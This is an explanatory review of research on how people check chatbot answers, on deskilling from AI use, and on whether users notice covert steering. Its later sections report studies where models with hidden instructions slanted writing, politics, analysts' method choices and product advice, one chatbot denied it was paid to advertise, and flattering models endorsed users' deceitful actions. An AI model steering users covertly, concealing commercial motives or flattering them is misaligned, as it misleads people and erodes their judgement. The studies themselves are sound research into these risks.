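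Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a passenger the wrong refund rule, and the passenger books a ticket relying on it. The passenger may not have doubted the answer, or may have doubted it but been too rushed to check. They may have opened the refund page and misread it. Or they may have read it correctly, noticed the contradiction and decided that the chatbot was more up to date. An experiment that records only the booking would not show which of these happened. In the formula for undetected errors, v covers the attempt to verify and d covers its success.

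Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies. Nearly all examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Several use tasks more ordinary than trick puzzles, and not all of their results suggest that users defer to the assistant without question.

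In one study, Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted plausible falsehoods in an assistant's answers while 77 people took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who relied on it too much tended to skip understanding the task and to paste in whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it. They had some doubt and didn't act on it, so this isn't quite surrender as Shaw and Nave define it.

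Spatharioti and colleagues compared an AI search tool with ordinary search for people choosing a car. The AI tool sometimes gave wrong product information. People reported a more satisfying experience with it even when their decisions were less accurate, so customer satisfaction is poor evidence that a chatbot's errors are harmless.

A medical experiment by Bean and colleagues found nearly the opposite of surrender. They asked 1,298 members of the public to identify the condition and decide what to do in ten medical scenarios. Working alone, the AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual resources. If they had given the models all the details and copied the answers, they should have scored far higher. They may have left out important symptoms, or received the right suggestion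 and not used it.

The tasks and measures in these studies differ too much to give an everyday equivalent of the 80% figure. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to establish whether organisations' chatbots make people less careful than ordinary search does. They also use "cognitive surrender" differently, following a 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, to mean the end state of a long process, in which regular users leave it to the AI to monitor the quality of their thinking. Accepting a wrong answer to one puzzle is weak evidence that someone has reached that state.

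### Who resists wrong answers

Trust in AI was the best predictor of who accepted wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. People who scored one standard deviation higher on trust, a fairly large difference, had more than four times the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and finding the right one. A score one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of effortful thinking went with odds about half as high, and the same difference on a two-minute test of solving unfamiliar problems went with odds a little over a third as high.

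The link with trust appeared in both of the first two experiments. But enjoyment of thinking didn't significantly predict whether people followed the assistant's advice in either experiment, and the problem-solving test predicted it only in the first. People who do well on such a test can probably solve more of the puzzles themselves, so they may reject wrong answers because they recognise them, without being more cautious than other people.

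These links are all correlations. Participants rated their trust after the task, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, so accepting the assistant's answers may have raised their trust, and trust may also have led them to accept the answers.

Knowing about AI doesn't clearly protect users. In both experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their test scores more. The correlations were small, about 0.2, and people may misjudge their knowledge of AI just as they misjudge their scores. Blanchard and colleagues cite research suggesting the opposite, in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because it seemed magical. They add that nobody has studied receptivity and reliance together.

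People can also avoid wrong advice by not asking for it. In the second puzzle experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the assistant once or never. Its errors made little difference to them, but they also missed its right answers. Without a deadline, they solved 51.5% of the puzzles, while frequent users solved 80.0% when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, or about 50% overall. With a more accurate assistant, the people who seldom asked would have solved fewer puzzles than frequent users.

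The strongest evidence on why people reject an assistant's wrong answers concerns their circumstances. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned some participants to receive payment and feedback, which most real assistants don't offer, and those participants rejected twice as many wrong answers. Because the assignment was random, personality can't easily explain the difference.

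## Whether long use weakens the ability to detect errors

Months or years of using an assistant could make people worse at catching its mistakes. Losing an unaided ability through regular use of an aid is called deskilling. News reports use the word for several changes, not all of them losses of skill.

### Lost practice, missed learning and less effort

Suppose three people translate worse when their AI assistants go offline. The first is a professional who has let hers draft everything for five years and has forgotten idioms she used to know. The second is a graduate who used one throughout his language course and never learned the idioms. The third knows the idioms but, after an hour of instant answers, can't be bothered to think. The professional could recover her skill with practice, the graduate has no earlier skill to recover, and the third may be back to normal by the next morning.

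Lost practice and missed learning both lower the catch rate, d, because people lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. Reduced effort mainly lowers the checking rate, v, though it can also lower d if people abandon checks partway through. Each change needs a different kind of study.

| Change | People to study | Comparison | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | People who already have the skill | Unaided performance before and after months of work, with AI use assigned at random | A larger fall among AI users that persists after a break and when they are paid to do well |
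| Missed learning | Beginners | Unaided tests weeks after a course taught with or without AI | Lower scores among those who learned with AI |
| Less effort | Anyone who can do the task | Performance straight after help ends, with and without a reward, and again the next day | More skipping and less care, which a reward or a break removes |

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring changes in skill with repeated "AI-off" tests. They subtract a person's earlier unaided score from the later one and divide by the time between tests. Someone who scores 80% in January and 74% in July is losing one percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida tried the measure only in a computer simulation where they set the rate of skill loss themselves, so their results aren't evidence that real people lose skill. The measure also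 needs a comparison group, since scores can fall because people are bored or the later test is harder.

### A month of judging news with a chatbot

The study closest to everyday use of an assistant is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions of about 40 minutes, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Twenty-eight dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 who failed attention checks, which left 67.

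In each session, people first judged whether four news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and two were fake. People then discussed the items with a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterward, they judged the same items again and then judged new ones without help.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
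| The same items after discussing them with the chatbot, compared with before | +21.3 points on average |
| New items judged alone straight after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items judged alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not statistically significant) |

The 15-point fall is measured from the end of the first session, when people had already talked to the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a fall from their performance before the study started. Measuring from before they had used the chatbot gives the 6.8-point fall, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The lab's own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, correctly says that performance declined immediately after AI use.

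A lost skill should be missing at both the start and the end of a session. People began the week 4 session only a little worse, if at all, than they had begun the study, and did clearly worse after four conversations with the chatbot. This looks more like reduced effort than lost skill. Rani and colleagues say that short-term dependence or mental fatigue probably explains at least part of the decline, and that people seem to have partly recovered between sessions. Fatigue would also have affected people in week 0, so it could explain the decline only if they tired more quickly by week 4, as people might when doing the same task for the third time.

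Unaided accuracy after using the chatbot fell by about 13 points every two weeks on fake items but hardly changed on real ones. If people had simply become more willing to call everything real, they should have got more of the real items right, unless they were already getting nearly all of them right. They may have become worse at telling real from fake, or they may have looked less carefully, since a good fake looks real at a glance.

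The study had no comparison group that did the same three sessions without a chatbot, so the decline might have happened anyway. It also used only 49 news items, and a few very convincing fakes could have lowered the week 4 scores if they came up more often then. Lost practice is an unlikely explanation, because each person discussed only about 12 items with the chatbot over the month, too few to displace much practice for anyone who regularly reads the news.

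The conversations give mixed evidence about whether people became less critical. Measured by keywords, agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5% between weeks 0 and 4. But people also questioned it more, with questioning rising from 12.8% to 17.7% in week 2 and still at 15.6% in week 4. Rani and colleagues class 21% of participants as "dependency developers", who gradually became passive, and 12% as "growing skeptics", who became more critical. These percentages deserve little weight, because the paper illustrates both groups with the same remark by the same participant.

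The study also can't show whether people became worse at catching the chatbot's errors, such as calling a fake photograph real. The researchers started with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot misjudged. People who started with a wrong judgement changed it in 81% of conversations, but these conversations covered only items kept because the chatbot had judged them correctly.

### Doctors who look for polyps with and without AI

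Many articles on deskilling cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and after that it was switched on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

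The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies, a relative fall of about a fifth. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

These doctors had the skill to begin with, and the outcome matters to patients. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the system, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical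 AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

The results on days when the AI was on give some support to that second possibility. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Either the doctors' own performance fell by more than the AI added, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could also have been due to chance.

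Other details make a simple loss of skill a less convincing explanation. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as happens when an unusually good spell ends. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. They found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards, though these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks doctors may have changed their habits instead.

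Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, suggesting that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Budzyń and colleagues didn't have data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this explanation.

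In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to mark polyps may watch each frame less closely and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This is possible, but the study didn't measure whether doctors had got better at anything else. Even if they had, patients examined without AI would still depend on their doctor to spot polyps. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

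*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), did not find the same effect. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

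| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The adjusted fall in the Polish study was 31%, which is outside that range, although the two studies counted different growths. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that they kept the gain afterward. The less experienced doctors seem to have learned little from using the AI.

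Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI, which again points to attention or effort rather than lost knowledge. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied much on AI. It hadn't improved their detection, and they may have largely ignored it.

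The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. Every doctor went through the three periods in the same order, with no comparison group, and the less experienced ones had worked for about two years by the last period, so ordinary experience could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies after AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline over three years after AI was introduced, but experience gained over those years could have hidden a loss there too.

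### Giving up after AI help ends

Randomised experiments can rule out changes in patients or workload as explanations. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants worked on a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they did three more problems alone. The comparison group did all the same problems without AI.

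The table shows what people did with the last three problems.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people analysed | AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading comprehension, 168 people | AI earlier | 76% | 8% | 16% |
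| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people with AI could meet this requirement by copying the AI's answers. The requirement and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 with AI (3%), so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group.

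In the second experiment, the researchers first tested everyone without AI and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping, which Liu and colleagues treat as a measure of persistence, was no longer significant, but it was significant again in the reading experiment.

Giving up can explain only about half of the harm. If all the additional people who skipped a problem after using AI had solved it instead, the gaps in problems solved would still be 8, 3 and 6 points, because people who had used AI also gave more wrong answers. They may have taken less care or been out of practice, since the comparison group had just worked through similar problems by hand. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

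They also don't show that any of this lasts, because each session took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards. People earned the same amount however many problems they solved, and were told in the instructions that there was no penalty for wrong answers. A reward for correct answers might have kept some of them from giving up, as payment and feedback helped people with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

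In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. We can't conclude from this that hints are harmless and answers aren't, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, much more than the comparison group, even though they had no more help. The people in these groups therefore probably differed in ways that the earlier test didn't measure.

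Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might persist less. After getting answers in seconds, they may find their own pace frustratingly slow. They also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone. Both ideas could apply to checking an assistant's answers. Ten minutes spent reading a source feels longer to someone who has just had a summary in three seconds. This would raise c, the perceived burden of a check in the formula for when checking is worthwhile, even though the check takes no longer than before.

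### Students who may never learn the skill

Missed learning is likely to matter most for people still at school or college. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for it in ten years of records from ALEKS, an American online system for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to answer by moving points and lines inside ALEKS. If students were using AI, they should have started finishing word problems faster after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but not graph problems.

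The time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems over the next 11 quarters. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, and didn't detectably change in Grade 5 (ages ten and eleven). In a related placement test, college students also began answering word problems faster when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. If they had become quicker at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings.

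To measure what students knew, the study used 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of getting a word problem right had fallen by an estimated 25% relative to graph problems. If half of students would otherwise have answered a question correctly, about 43% would after a fall of this size. The estimated fall in the odds is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

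Rismanchian and colleagues go too far in arguing that only AI use can explain why results got worse under supervision and better without it, because the two changes could have different causes. Students who paste questions into ChatGPT will do better in unsupervised tests whether or not their knowledge has declined. Their knowledge of word problems could have declined for another reason, such as worse teaching during the pandemic. The researchers also never observed anyone using AI, and the records of study time and of test results come from different sets of students. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

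A randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues makes that explanation more plausible. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who had no access, those with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without GPT-4. A version set up to guide students instead of answering for them did less harm.

Teaching software can also help people learn. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of earlier studies. It found that intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt lessons to each student, produced moderate to large gains when students genuinely engaged with them. That research predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that today's assistants teach well.

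### Would people miss more of an assistant's mistakes?

These studies measured whether people could do a task alone. None of them gave people wrong answers from an assistant after a long period of use and counted how many they caught. Checking an answer is different from doing the task alone. For example, a patient can compare a dose with the leaflet in the packet without knowing any pharmacology. When users can look the answer up, they need to be able to find a good source and understand it, and most of the tasks in these studies didn't test that.

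Skill matters more when the user has to recognise the error from their own knowledge, as Illingworth did with the invented finding about poetry. It matters most when an assistant leaves something out. A doctor using AI has to notice any polyp the system hasn't marked, which takes the same skill as finding polyps without it. If the Polish doctors really had become worse at this, they would probably also have missed more of the polyps the AI didn't mark. But asking ChatGPT about rent or an election is a very different task from looking for polyps on a screen.

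The formula for undetected errors gives a rough estimate of the effect of a loss that size. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and d falls by 21%, the relative fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate. For an ordinary user with v initially at 40% and d at 50%, the undetected error rate, U, rises from 4% to about 4.2%. For a careful professional with both initially at 90%, it rises from 0.95% to about 1.8%. Deskilling would therefore make little difference to people who already catch few errors, but it could nearly double the number that a good checker misses.

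People who use an assistant for a long time may also learn where it tends to go wrong. Illingworth, for example, has learned to look out for exaggerated findings. This experience could raise d even while a person's knowledge of the subject fades. Studies that test people without the AI can't detect this benefit, because the experience is useful only when the AI is present.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, asking whether they felt able to check AI answers. Confidence in their ability to verify answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%. The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so a change of that size amounts to one or two people. The mix of respondents also changed, with students making up 43% of the first survey and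 61% of the last, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

Lower confidence wouldn't necessarily mean lower skill, because people who have seen an assistant make subtle mistakes may have realised that checking is harder than they thought. Hümmer and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest of four mathematics problems to 47.8% on the hardest, which is not a decline over time.

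The survey gives a more useful hint about how people check. The share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52.4% to 69.6%. Such a check isn't independent if the same assistant gave the original answer. But nearly everyone still used the internet to solve problems, and more than three quarters still asked other people.

Hümmer and colleagues suggest testing directly whether people can find the errors in deliberately wrong AI solutions. Researchers could do this before and after a year of regular use, and include some errors that people can look up and others that they have to recognise. Keeping a comparison group away from assistants for a year would be difficult now that about half of American adults use chatbots. It would be easier to ask randomly chosen regular users to do part of their work without an assistant.

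## Whether users can notice manipulation

Even users who check every fact may miss that an assistant is steering them, since it can do so using only true statements. For example, an assistant could tell a saver ten true things about an investment fund and leave out that it charges twice as much as similar funds.

### Mistakes, persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation influences a person's beliefs or choices through concealment or by bypassing their judgement. Open persuasion does neither. A saver who asks ChatGPT for the strongest case for investing in a fund knows the answer will be one-sided and can allow for that. The same answer would be manipulative if the saver had asked for impartial advice and the fund had secretly paid for the recommendation.

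Honest mistakes occur wherever the model is weak, so some will make the fund look better than it is and others will make it look worse, whereas steered answers lean the same way each time. Someone who collected a hundred answers about funds might see the pattern, but the saver has only one or two. The lean doesn't have to be deliberate. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) note that a model may be opinionated by accident, and that its opinions may vary with the user, product and context.

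### Why a good record is weak evidence

People learn how far to trust an assistant mainly from answers they can judge. A company that wanted its assistant to favour its own products would have no reason to tamper with answers about recipes or football. Good answers on those subjects would even help the company by building trust it could exploit elsewhere.

Suppose a user has checked 200 answers and found no mistakes. If the assistant got 5% of answers wrong and each check had an 80% chance of exposing a mistake, the chance of finding none would be only about 1 in 3,500. The user can safely conclude that the assistant gets less than 5% of answers wrong.

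Now suppose the user is worried about a slant on one subject, which accounts for 1% of the answers they checked. Checking an answer on that subject has only a 5% chance of exposing the slant, because the individual facts are true. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²⁰⁰, or about 90%. A user who initially thought such a slant had a 10% chance of existing should still put the chance at about 9%. If none of the 200 answers was on that subject, the record provides no direct evidence about the slant.

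Steering can also differ between users. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred people's age range, gender, occupation, interests and personality from half an hour of conversation or less, and used the profile to choose and word adverts. Two users of such an assistant could discover that it had steered them differently only if they compared answers. If it steered everyone the same way, comparing answers would falsely reassure them. An outside auditor who put the same questions to several assistants would be more likely to detect this kind of steering.

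### Writing assistants with an opinion

Jakesch's experiment is an early test of whether people notice a slant in an AI's suggestions. In it, 1,506 Americans each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the rest had a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favourable to social media for some people and critical for others.

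In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by an average of 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. These effects are small, but they came from a few minutes of writing.

Few people in Jakesch and colleagues' study noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed, and even then more than half called it balanced. People seem to notice a slant mainly because it clashes with what they already think, which gives them little protection if they haven't formed an opinion or if the assistant pushes them further in a direction they already lean. However, the researchers asked about people's earlier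 opinions only at the end, so the assistant may have influenced some of those answers.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who saw biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and the list had a weaker effect. Something about writing alongside the suggestions therefore added to the effect of the arguments themselves.

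About 30% of the people who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. A person who rejects a suggestion has still read it, and may feel that rejecting it was enough to avoid being influenced.

To test warnings in the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured 1,097 people's opinions and weeks later had them write about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some people about the assistant's bias before they began writing and others right after they finished. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Dolan describes it as an explicit statement about bias. The failure is more striking if the warning was explicit, since people could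 hardly have misunderstood it.

A warning of this kind may fail because people can't tell which of their thoughts came from the assistant. They can simply replace a wrong date, but to correct for a slanted argument they would have to work out how far it had changed their view and what it had left out. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better if they appeared next to each biased suggestion.

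Science News reports that about three quarters of participants with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions, found that writers felt in full control and did not notice the influence. However, these experiments used strongly slanted assistants. A milder slant would presumably be harder to notice but change fewer minds.

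### Slanted chatbots and spotting the slant

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 participants, half Republicans and half Democrats, could ask a chatbot whatever they liked. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants asked it about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They also played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

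The chatbots influenced even people from the opposing party. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the three chatbots used. For example, all of them appealed to values and repeated themselves. They differed in which aspects of the issue they emphasised. The conservative chatbot focused on the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one focused on equity and support for vulnerable residents. Someone watching for pushy language would have found about as much of it in the neutral chatbot as in the other two.

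When the researchers asked directly whether the chatbot was biased, 54% of people who had used a biased one said it probably or definitely was. That is well above the 10% to 30% in the earlier writing experiment, but asking about bias can itself make people suspicious. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people would call a neutral chatbot biased.

People who spotted the bias shifted about as much as people who didn't. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit from spotting it, and the researchers didn't assign people at random to spot the bias. But the result agrees with Williams-Ceci's finding on warnings. Users can usually reject a factual error once they notice it, but a slant may keep most of its influence even after they do.

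However, people can change their opinions without being manipulated. On topics liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot also moved people in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. People who had never heard of a law may simply have learned what it does and liked it.

### Experts and an honest agent with a hidden lean

Experts might resist manipulation better than the public. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate how an advice scheme had affected farms in a fictional agricultural cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The task involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options.

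In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know that it favoured one of the options.

Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its lean had no effect. The lean also made them much more likely to abandon an option they had already picked. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. But its leans on the four choices of method correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Someone may therefore be able to sway an analyst's conclusion by influencing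 how the analyst measures a result, without arguing for the conclusion itself.

When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked people to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The trial comes close to a case of steering people with only true statements, since a reader who verified each of the agent's claims would still have followed a choice made by coin flip. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

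The study is weaker evidence that the experts were careless. Because both options were defensible, deferring to a competent colleague's preference would have been reasonable and had no downside. People asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it rather than name whoever suggested it, so the 15% figure doesn't show that the other 85% were unaware of the influence. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

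### Adverts inside answers

Advertising gives someone a clear financial motive to steer users. In Tang's experiment, 179 people used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 and included no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts in its answers. One person who asked for help with a job application got a cover letter that praised the design tool Canva.

Between two thirds and seven eighths of people who got adverts noticed that the chatbot was mentioning brands, but fewer realised that these were adverts. One said the brands didn't seem odd because the course providers the chatbot recommended were popular and trustworthy. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, so the links made the adverts more credible, although links to sources usually help people check an answer.

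Participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when the answers contained unlabelled adverts. People may have liked having a specific product to look at. Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences in ratings are uncertain.

Labels didn't solve the problem, since about half of the people with labelled adverts never noticed the label and only four clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising instead, and one of them complained that it had at first denied being paid to advertise. An assistant's answer about its own motives isn't an independent check, because whoever arranged the advertising can also have the assistant deny it. Still, the groups with labelled adverts were generally more sceptical of the chatbot, so clearer labels might help.

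*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested advertising on people making a real choice of a book, which they could later give up for a dollar. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. They then asked people which books it had promoted and scored each person by the proportion of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias. The average score was 17.9%, and it fell to 9.5% when the researchers also instructed the model to conceal its intent. A person who named two books and got one right would score 50%, so these averages aren't the shares of people who noticed the promotion, but they show that people could seldom tell which books the model was promoting.

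The experiments measured awareness in such different ways that their figures don't form a single scale.

| Influence | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opinionated writing assistant, 2023 | People who denied that it was balanced | 10% if it agreed with them, 30% if it didn't |
| Politically biased chatbot | People who said it was biased when asked | 54% |
| Coding agent with a hidden lean | People who mentioned the agent when justifying their choices | 15% |
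| Labelled adverts in answers | People who noticed the label | About half |
| Chatbot promoting sponsored books | Average accuracy in naming the promoted books | 17.9%, or 9.5% with concealment |

In all these cases, the researchers asked people about the experience afterwards. Nobody asks ordinary users whether their assistant seemed biased, so fewer of them may ever consider the possibility.

### Open persuasion and accuracy

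Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how far chatbots can shift political opinions by arguing for a position. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so this was closer to open persuasion than to the hidden leans described above.

In a study published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts and figures, but they became less accurate as they did so. The version built to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30% of its checkable claims were inaccurate.

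In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Chatbots were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

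The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy gives users some protection, because a chatbot that tries to be as persuasive as possible is likely to say things that a search would disprove. But the inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. Someone using a chatbot to manipulate people could avoid detection by keeping to true statements and accepting a smaller effect on users' opinions. Tailoring might also help them, even if it doesn't make the arguments more convincing, because they could avoid targeting the users most likely to check.

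Neither study shows how many people would notice a chatbot that was arguing covertly. A person who knows that a chatbot supports Harris can discount its claims, but someone who asks a supposedly neutral assistant to explain tax policy sees no reason to.

### Flattery that people prefer

Sycophancy can distort a user's judgement even when nobody intends to push a view, and people often like it. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including actions that involved deceit. In experiments with 1,604 people, some discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant and others with one that didn't flatter them. The first group became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

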